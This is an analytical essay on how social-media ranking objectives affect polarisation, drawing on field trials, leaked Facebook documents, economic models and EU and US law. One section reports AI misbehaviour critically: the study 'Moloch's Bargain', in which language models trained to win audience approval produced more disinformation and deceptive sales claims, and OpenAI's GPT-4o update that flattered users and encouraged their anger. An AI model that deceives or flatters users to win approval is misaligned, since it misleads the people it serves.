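Here "bridging" is the average of the six qualities, "persuasion" includes fearmongering and stereotyping, and "toxicity" includes insults and threats. Suppose a moving personal story ends by abusing Republicans. To use invented scores, it might get 0.6 for bridging, 0.5 for persuasion and 0.5 for toxicity, a total of 0.1. A dry explanation of a tax bill might get 0.4 for bridging, 0.1 for persuasion and 0 for toxicity, a total of 0.35. Uprank Bridging would put the story first, while the rule with the subtraction would put the explanation first.

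### Six months on Facebook, X and Reddit

The trial followed 9,386 Americans from September 2024 to February 2025. Each person had either one of the five rules or the platforms' ordinary ranking across Facebook, X and Reddit. Stray and colleagues announced in advance that they would pool all five rules in their main analysis, because a single rule might have too small an effect to detect.

The paper's index of affective polarisation combined people's ratings of the two parties with their answers about how comfortable they would be having friends from each. Pooled across the ranking rules, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from just above zero to 0.05. The gap between the two party ratings, which averaged about 40 degrees, narrowed by 1.5 degrees, with an interval from a narrowing of 3.0 degrees to a widening of 0.1. The drop in the index is therefore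 statistically significant at the usual level, but the narrowing of the gap, which the paper's abstract features, is not.

The 1.5 degrees that Stray and colleagues found and the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found measure different things, although Stray's team calls them similar. Piccardi's figure covers only feelings about the other party, while Stray's also includes any cooling towards people's own party. That cooling seems to have made up about half of the change in Stray's index. If so, feelings about the other party probably warmed by less than one degree.

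Only two rules significantly reduced polarisation on their own: Add News (0.044 standard deviations) and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic (0.042). The estimates for the other three were also in the direction of less polarisation, and the trial was too small to show which rule was best. Diverse Approval, the rule closest to the textbook idea of bridging, had the smallest estimate, at 0.011. The researchers had not systematically checked the language model's predictions of what each party would like, so poor predictions may explain this result.

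Most other outcomes did not change. The researchers found no effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about how much the other side supports it. People did not know more about the news, even with Add News, which its designers built to inform them. Trust in other people rose slightly.

Users' reported experiences worsened by 0.038 standard deviations. The questions asked whether they had learned something useful, connected with someone, or seen something upsetting or bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that seeing more news about the other side may be "kind of a downer", and acknowledges that the team hadn't tested the rules on users first. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic looks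 like the best compromise, since it reduced polarisation without a significant decline in reported experiences.

### Whether engagement was sacrificed

The paper's full title describes reducing polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement". People spent only a few minutes a day on each site in their desktop browsers. That daily use fell by 0.37 minutes (roughly 7 per cent) on Facebook and by 0.2 minutes (roughly 11 per cent) on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes (roughly 11 per cent) on X. For the three platforms together, the estimated change was a loss of 0.19 minutes, or about 2 per cent, with an interval from a loss of 0.40 to a gain of 0.03. The total number of likes, shares and other reactions did not detectably change.

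So the claim roughly holds for the three platforms combined, but no company owns all three. Meta gains nothing when people spend longer on X, and it is unlikely to overlook a 7 per cent fall on Facebook.

The pooled figures are supposed to cover all five rules, but they match the paper's separate results for the two Uprank Bridging rules almost to the third decimal place, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. A simple average of the five rules' results gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and only +0.13 on X. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute a day, so the rise on X is less general than the headline figure suggests.

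The results for the two rules that reduced polarisation support the title better. Total time changed by −0.03 minutes a day with "Add News" and by −0.06 minutes a day with "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", and neither change was significant. The extension could not measure changes in phone use.

More than 250,000 people started the screening questions, 17,095 installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed the first survey, and only 3,739 answered the last one. The comparison between the treated and control groups is probably still sound. Everyone kept their ordinary feed for at least two weeks after signing up, so those who left in the first week cannot have been reacting to a new ranking, and the two groups completed later surveys at about the same rate. It is less clear whether the results apply to people who scroll on their phones and would never install a researcher's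 extension.

The result may also depend on X. Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before the trial, polarisation fell by an estimated 0.015 standard deviations, which was not significant. When the researchers included people who used X for up to five minutes a week, the estimate returned to 0.027, so the pattern isn't clear. The evidence that these rules work on Facebook or Reddit alone is weak.

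### Turning down the loudest accounts on Bluesky

Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, lets outsiders build feeds, so researchers can replace its ranking altogether. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports a trial by William Brady and colleagues of 2,000 Democrats and Republicans, published in *Nature*. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, each participant had one of three feeds: one ranked by engagement, like those of X and Meta, a chronological feed, or a "diversified extremity" feed that reduced the influence of very active and extreme accounts.

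Northwestern University gives two different descriptions of how that last feed worked. One says the design also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. The other, Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), says the feed did not judge content and only reduced the reach of accounts that engagement ranking tends to amplify. If Kellogg Insight is right, the drop in toxic posts is a finding about who writes them, whereas a drop would be expected if the rule also screened for toxicity.

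Northwestern reports that engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it, compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight puts the rise in political posts after the election at 57.3 per cent. The diversified feed showed people less toxic content and less outrage than engagement ranking did.

People with the engagement-ranked feed also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, and they overestimated that hostility. This is a belief about other people's feelings, so it should not be counted as a rise in the participants' own dislike. Surprisingly, people who saw more toxic posts in the engagement-ranked feed also underestimated their network's tolerance for such posts. Brady guesses that toxic posts start fights in the replies, which readers take as a sign of disapproval.

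None of the feeds significantly changed how much people posted, liked or shared. After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with engagement ranking did. This could help persuade platforms to adopt a diversified feed, but the finding may not generalise. Bluesky's users lean left, and many may have been unusually keen to avoid political outrage in the weeks after Donald Trump won.

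| | Piccardi and colleagues | Stray and colleagues | Brady's Bluesky trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and length | 1,256 on X, 10 days | 9,386 on Facebook, X and Reddit, 6 months | 2,000 on Bluesky, 8 weeks |
| Change to the ranking | Hostile posts moved down or up | Five rules, most of them bridging | Engagement, chronological or diversified feed |
| Effect on hostility | Other party rated 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder | Gap between party ratings 1.5 degrees narrower; index down 0.03 standard deviations | Engagement ranking made people's networks seem more hostile |
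| Cost in use | Somewhat less time and fewer likes when hostile posts moved down | Minutes a day: Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.2, X +0.32 | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing |

### What people believe and what they value

A ranking can also change what people think is true. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes a laboratory-style experiment by Jason Burton and colleagues that tested this. First, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Then 1,000 others stated their beliefs on those topics, read feeds of three posts each, and stated their beliefs again. The researchers used the first group's votes to choose the posts for these feeds in five ways.

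Of the five kinds of feed, the one showing posts that the reader's own political side had liked produced the most polarised and least accurate beliefs. Posts that both sides had liked increased agreement on some topics but not all. Another feed, which showed posts likely to make the group's judgements more accurate, did improve accuracy. Yet readers rated the posts from their own side as more insightful, so a platform that asked users which feed taught them most could easily choose one that made their beliefs less accurate. However, the experiment showed only three posts at a time, which is unlike real scrolling, and it measured beliefs rather than dislike of the other side.

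Another proposal is to rank posts by the values users say they hold. X's own ranking tends not to do this, at least for the Democrats studied by Epstein and colleagues. In Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues' *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2026), a language model labels each post with the values it expresses, and the feed ranks posts by the positive or negative weights the user has given those values.

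Across 188 feeds ranked in this way, the average rank correlation with X's original order was 0.06, which means that about 53 per cent of pairs of posts kept their original order, compared with 50 per cent in a random shuffle. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, users could tell which of two unlabelled feeds followed their values, but they found it harder when they had adjusted several values at once. So the method gives people something like what they asked for, but nobody has shown that it makes them less hostile. It might not, because users can ask for posts about power and winning.

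### When hiding toxic posts made people lonelier

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, found that people were less happy when abuse was removed from their feeds. Some of the researchers had worked on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and they used a similar extension on the same three platforms. For six weeks it hid every post and comment that at least a third of readers would probably call toxic. The 664 participants had no sign that anything was missing.

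Filtering out toxic posts raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same proportion of posts at random had no such effect, so missing posts alone don't explain the increase. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter also removed some of users' social contact, because many toxic posts come from friends or from the user's own political side. Consistent with this, the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where discussions form around topics more than friendships.

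This is one fairly small study with a surprising result, and it needs repeating. It doesn't flatly contradict the other trials, though. The five rules in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had no detectable effect on well-being, but none of them hid everything toxic. Piccardi's participants felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but someone can feel calmer while scrolling and still be lonelier after six weeks. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest putting a warning on toxic posts so users can decide whether to open them, and treating posts from friends more leniently than those from celebrities and institutions.

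### Whether a degree or two matters

Researchers often convert these effects into years. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) compares Piccardi's two degrees to three years of change in the American population, and Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees to two and a half years. The arithmetic is right, but the conversion makes the effects look larger than they are, because national polarisation grows by only about 0.6 degrees a year. Six months of better ranking would reduce a gap of 40 degrees to about 39.

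The argument for taking the effects seriously is that a company can apply a ranking rule to all its users and leave it on. If everyone's feed changed, people might also pass on fewer hostile posts, so the effect could be larger than in the trials. By contrast, one-off attempts to reduce partisan dislike, such as conversations and videos, move the ratings by 5.4 degrees on average, according to a review that Stray and colleagues cite, but there is serious doubt about how long the change lasts and how many people they could reach.

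The case against is that the larger effect has not been demonstrated. The team called the benefits "potentially compounding" in its announcement, but in the paper it suspected that the effect had reached equilibrium by six months, which would mean it had stopped growing. Six months under the five rules improved party ratings no more than one week under Piccardi's, though the rules were different. Support for violence, which worries people much more than a low party rating does, did not change. Piccardi's team removed nine-tenths of the hostile posts from people's feeds and ratings rose by two degrees, so those posts seem to account for only a small part of how Americans feel about the other party, at least over a week.

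The new trials do not clearly overturn the null result from Facebook in 2020. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found an effect too small for the 2020 experiment to detect reliably. It attributes its success to better rules, but the chronological feed tested in 2020 might have had an equally small effect that the experiment missed.

Both answers seem right, but they address different questions. On this evidence, changing the ranking won't end American polarisation. But a company has to order its posts somehow, and if one rule makes people slightly less hostile with almost no drop in use, that small benefit is reason enough to prefer it. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic may be such a rule. Members of the team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that will let people on Bluesky and related apps choose feeds of this kind. It will show whether people want these feeds, but because users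 will choose their own, it won't by itself show how the feeds affect people who wouldn't have chosen one.

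## Whether a better objective survives publishers, profit and law

Only a few thousand people had feeds that used the ranking rules Stray and colleagues tested, so nobody wrote posts to suit those rules. If a large platform adopted one of them, publishers and politicians would soon work out which posts it favoured, and the company would bear any loss of advertising revenue. Facebook changed the objective of its whole feed in 2018, partly to improve users' well-being, and leaked documents show in unusual detail how people responded.

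### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with other people, and he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. Drawing on internal documents, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

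Facebook measured its success with a points system.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. In an invented example, a baby photo gets 60 likes and two long comments, while a post accusing a politician of lying gets 10 likes, six angry faces and ten long comments. Before multipliers, the photo earns 120 points and the accusation 340.

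Public posts could also gain from "downstream MSI", a prediction of how many comments and shares a post would collect as people passed it on. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026), in *Ranking for engagement*, quote a Facebook document saying that a newspaper's or politician's post owed its place in the feed mainly to this prediction. The prediction depended on whether the reader would reshare the post and set off reactions among friends, not on whether the reader would like it.

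The change worked by some measures. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had expected, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users in summer 2018, many said their feeds had got worse.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. One of his examples was a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. He wrote that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform".

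Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50 to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

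These accounts aren't proof. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had a reason to attack the new ranking, and a party that has become more hostile may blame an algorithm to excuse itself. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a security firm's estimate that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent in 15 months, but the period began with the clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain the rise. The parties' complaints are still useful evidence, because they came from several countries, described the same change and admitted to behaviour that reflects badly on the parties themselves.

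### Which corrections Facebook accepted

In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", meaning posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Colleagues later focused on downstream MSI. Early tests showed that reducing its role for political and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

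Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. According to her memo, he was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". He was therefore using MSI to judge a change that was meant to correct MSI's flaws. If angry comments had raised the score, removing them would lower it, even if users were better off.

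In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. User surveys had encouraged the company to show less politics. Lars Backstrom, the vice president for ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects, and that people will find some way to exploit any optimisation. A spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

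Stone's answer is correct about the origins of polarisation, but it doesn't address the complaint that the new objective had made political posts harsher. The correction was also voluntary, so Meta could reverse it, and in January 2025 it did. The company announced that it would again treat political posts from accounts people follow more like other posts, and rank them partly by what users like and view.

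### How ranking changes what people post

The Facebook documents are the most direct support for Clementson's November 2026 argument. He describes engagement ranking as a "selection environment" that rewards some messages, so the people who post learn which messages spread, and the supply of posts available to everyone gradually changes. A trial that alters the feeds of a few thousand readers can't detect this change, because both groups in the trial choose from the same altered supply.

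The supply of angry posts can grow in two ways. A party's staff may learn to write angrier posts, as the Polish team said it had. Even if nobody changes their style, authors who were already angry may gain followers and post more, while milder ones lose their audience and give up. Removing the reward might quickly reverse the first change, but the second would take longer because the milder authors would have to come back.

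*From likes to trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) reviews research in which ordinary users learn from likes that attention-grabbing posts win approval, accurate or not, until sharing such posts becomes a habit. It proposes letting users respond with a "trust" button, and reports that this kept engagement up while reducing misinformation. This suggests that a better reward can improve what people share, though more accurate posts are not necessarily more civil.

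Germano and colleagues offer a mathematical account of part of the process. In their model, each person has a view on some question and can click on news articles. People may also "highlight" an article, for example by liking or sharing it, if it is close to their own view. Those with extreme views are more likely to do so. In the simplest version, someone whose view is half a standard deviation from the centre highlights a suitable article 12 per cent of the time, and someone two standard deviations away does so 86 per cent of the time. An article's popularity is

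popularity = clicks + *η* × highlights

where *η* is the extra weight the platform gives to a highlight. The most popular articles appear first, and people click more on what appears first.

Suppose a platform ranks articles by clicks plus *η* times highlights. A moderate article has 100 clicks and 10 highlights, while an extreme one has 60 clicks and 40 highlights. If *η* is 0, the moderate article leads by 100 to 60. If *η* is 10, the extreme article leads by 460 to 200. Germano and colleagues prove that raising *η* increases engagement, but also polarisation and the average distance between what people read and the truth. Personalising the ranking increases polarisation further.

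The result depends on people with extreme views being more likely to highlight articles they agree with. If everyone were equally likely to do so, a higher *η* would favour articles near the truth, because most people's views are near it. The same weights that damage political news might therefore work well for restaurant reviews. The model has a fixed set of articles, so it can explain how ranking promotes extreme material but not why anyone writes more of it.

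To test the model, Germano and colleagues treated the 2018 change as a rise in *η*. They used 26,558 Italian survey responses from June 2017 to June 2018 to compare people who relied on the internet to form political opinions with people who did not. After the change, the share describing themselves as something other than moderate rose by 4.6 percentage points in the internet group relative to the other group (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 1 to 8 points). The average share for the whole sample was 36 per cent. They also report increases in affective polarisation, and similar evidence from the United States.

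This fits the supply-side argument better than the null results from 2020 do, because Facebook changed everyone's feed at once. But Italy held a general election on 4 March 2018, and the effect became statistically significant only from the third month after the change. The researchers controlled for events that affected everyone in a region at the same time, but could not rule out that the campaign affected internet users differently. The survey also didn't ask who used Facebook.

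The main evidence against a large effect comes from *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation*, a 2024 review by Ceren Budak and colleagues, which found that most people see little of the worst material. But the review warns that data are scarce outside the United States and Western Europe, and that harms may be more severe in those less-studied countries. Many of the complaints to Facebook came from them. A better test would be for a platform to change its ranking across one country, leave it unchanged in a similar country, and compare what politicians in each posted over the following year.

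### Language models trained to win approval

Publishers now use language models to write posts, and a model can adapt to an audience much faster than a newsroom can. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what a model learns when it is trained only to win. The study used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in three settings: advertising products, campaigning for election candidates and posting about news.

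In each setting, a model wrote two messages from the same source material, such as a product description. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different life stories, who each gave their thoughts and chose one message. The researchers then trained the model to produce the message that the majority preferred. A second method, called text feedback, also trained it to predict what the audience had thought about both messages. GPT-4o checked the resulting messages for deception and other problems on 1,024 new items per setting.

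After Qwen was trained with text feedback, its messages beat the untrained version's in 50.5 per cent of contests in sales, 53.0 per cent in elections and 57.5 per cent on social media. For Llama, the figures were 55.9, 54.9 and 52.4 per cent. The table shows how often the checker found each problem.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
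| Elections: populist language | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one campaign message, a candidate who had been a "defender of our Constitution" began attacking the "radical progressive left". In a post about a bombing, "at least 78" deaths became 80.

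The paper's headline figures make the bargain look worse than its table does. The best known, a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's rise from about 17 false posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's false posts became rarer. The abstract also sets a 6.3 per cent gain in sales beside a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, although these come from different training methods. The method with the larger gain in sales increased deception by only 5.7 per cent. Similarly, the abstract's election figures combine a gain in votes from Llama with increases in disinformation and populism from Qwen.

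El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by demographic profiles, such as age and income. On average, populist language still increased by 19 per cent and misleading sales claims by 18 per cent. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The finding about divisive language is therefore better supported than the one about false claims. It is also debatable whether populism is a fault, and El and Zou accept that it can express genuine public feeling.

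Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent, which shows that a model can learn from simulated buyers how to persuade real ones. But this doesn't mean real people reward deception, because they might notice false claims that the simulated audience missed. El and Zou suggest that training on real feedback could reduce the problem for this reason.

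Training on real user feedback did not prevent a similar failure at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

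Before the release, a small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for flattery and trusted the users' ratings. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future launches, even when the ratings are good. Approval, like clicks in a feed, was a poor guide because people can enjoy things that do them no good.

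### Who pays when engagement falls

OpenAI reversed its mistake within days, while Facebook took more than a year to extend a correction its own staff had proposed. One difference is that the flattering chatbot annoyed its own users, who could complain or leave, whereas hostile political posts mostly harm the people they attack, who have no way to penalise the platform.

Facebook's revenue in 2020 was $86 billion, nearly all of it from advertising. If revenue fell in proportion to use, the 7 per cent drop in time on Facebook that Stray and colleagues measured would have cost the company about $6 billion a year. This estimate is rough, because time spent reading an argument may be worth less to advertisers than time spent looking at friends' holiday photos. Users might benefit if they had regretted spending that time on Facebook, and rival platforms would gain if people went there instead.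 The public would benefit from calmer politics, but nobody would pay Facebook for it.

More engagement isn't always in the company's interest. Facebook accepted less time per user in 2018 in return for more interaction and more daily users, and an employee warned in a training video that "people will probably leave the app if it's bad for them". The risk of losing users gives a company a reason to correct an objective that harms them, provided it can measure the harm before they leave. The company has much less reason to correct an objective that harms other people.

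Germano and colleagues propose taxing each like or share to change the platform's incentive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform earns $1 for each unit of engagement. With a low weight on likes and shares, it gets 1,000 units, including 200 likes and shares. With a high weight, it gets 1,100 units, including 350. Without a tax, the platform earns $100 more with the high weight. With a tax of 80 cents per like or share, it keeps $840 with the low weight and $820 with the high one, so it prefers the low weight.

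The tax's main attraction is that officials wouldn't have to judge any post. But it would also discourage useful likes and shares, such as those for restaurant reviews. Germano and colleagues suggest different rates for politics and entertainment, but someone would then have to decide which posts are political. A platform could also avoid the tax by ranking posts by time spent, which may be no better for its users.

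Another possibility is to let users choose their own objective. In September 2026 Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta introduced MySky, a tool that lets Bluesky users inspect and change their feeds. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) points out that Meta had long said safer apps would break its products, yet agreed to new features for teenagers when nearly every state's attorney general sued. That undermines the claim that change is impossible, although it took a lawsuit to make Meta act.

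### European rules for feeds and classifiers

The European Union's Digital Services Act leaves the choice of ranking objective to the company. Platforms must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. These larger platforms must assess whether their systems endanger elections, public debate or fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination, and reduce any serious risk. The law lists changing the ranking as one remedy. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

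Regulators and courts have slowly moved towards policing ranking itself. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for misleading blue ticks, a poor advertising archive and refusing data to researchers, rather than for its ranking. In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, citing endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. A Dutch court had already ordered Meta in October 2025 to stop returning users to a feed based on profiling after they had chosen another.

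An alternative feed helps only the people who select it, and publishers will keep writing for the default. The duty to reduce risks could do more, because it applies to the default feed too. But a company can dispute what counts as a serious risk to public debate, and the mixed evidence on polarisation makes that easier.

For classifiers, the more important law is the EU's AI Act. It treats software as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess claims to essential benefits or if it is intended to target job advertisements. Providers must examine their training data for bias, test the software's accuracy and make human oversight possible. Under strict conditions, they may use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. The Act does not specify which error rate should be equal between groups, so a city in Amsterdam's position would still have to choose.

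These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them for such uses until as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

### Unintentional discrimination in American law

American law has long allowed some claims of disparate impact, the kind of unintentional discrimination that European regulators found in Facebook's job ads. Classifiers and ad auctions usually cause harm this way, because their designers rarely intend to exclude anyone. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. In December the Justice Department removed its rules against unintentional discrimination by organisations that receive federal money.

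The order did not repeal employment and housing laws, so workers and tenants can still sue. But few could find out how an ad auction treats them, let alone afford the statistical analysis. Meta's binding targets for housing ads came from a federal lawsuit. With fewer such cases, more systems will depend on voluntary corrections, like the weaker one Meta applied to job and credit ads.

### Meta's settlement with the states

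The largest American case about engagement-driven design ended in a settlement, which set no precedent. In 2023 a group of states accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to "entice, engage and ultimately ensnare" young people, as CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion* (2026) reports. Meta settled on 26 August 2026, in the second week of the trial in Oakland. The agreement needed court approval, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

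Several of the settlement's terms affect ranking. According to WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, young users will be able to choose a feed that doesn't use personal targeting, and an independent auditor will have broad access to information. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) also lists options for adjusting the algorithm and limits on visible like counts. The auditor may communicate directly with the attorneys general.

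Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large platforms agree to comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. This condition seems designed around competition, because Meta loses less from protecting teenagers if they can't move to a rival with fewer restrictions, and so can afford to pay more. The guaranteed sum averages $1.2 billion a year, about 1.4 per cent of Facebook's 2020 revenue, and the required design changes may matter more to the company than the payment.

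The agreement concerns compulsive use by children, so it doesn't require Meta to make adults' feeds less hostile. A feed without personal targeting wouldn't necessarily improve the political posts people see either, as the mixed results of Facebook's chronological feed in 2020 showed. Ortutay and Chan (2026) of the Associated Press report that Meta still faces lawsuits from individuals and school districts. Those cases could produce the rulings that this one did not.

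### Free speech and the power to choose posts

The US Constitution limits how a law could regulate a feed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court's majority treated a platform's selection and ordering of other people's posts as expression, like a newspaper editor's choices. It did not decide whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. A feed ranked purely by engagement might therefore have a weaker claim to protection than one that reflects the company's judgement about which posts are worth reading.

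Lower courts have reached different conclusions on related questions. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia decided that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so the law did not protect them. In 2025 another, in Virginia, ruled that arranging posts by algorithm was part of publishing them, so the law did protect it. In September 2025 a third, in California, let the state enforce most of its limits on personalised feeds for children, but blocked a rule about hiding like counts. Meta has since accepted limits on like counts in its settlement, so states may be able to negotiate restrictions that they could not impose by law.

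People also object that an official who can order a platform to demote hostile posts can decide what counts as hostile. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, made this complaint about Facebook's own change, calling "healthy" a "cover word" for showing fewer conservative videos. Facebook's documents give other reasons for the change, but his suspicion would be harder to dismiss if a government had ordered it. Piccardi and colleagues' list of hostile attitudes includes opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and a governing party could use such a category to demote posts from a rival party that refused to compromise.

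This objection is strongest against a law that prescribes a particular ranking, because even a bridging ranking, which rewards agreement between two sides, can bury a minority that both sides dislike. It is much weaker against laws that require companies to disclose how a feed works, offer a real alternative and admit independent auditors. Under those laws the company still chooses its objective, but outsiders can find out when it changes and measure the results.
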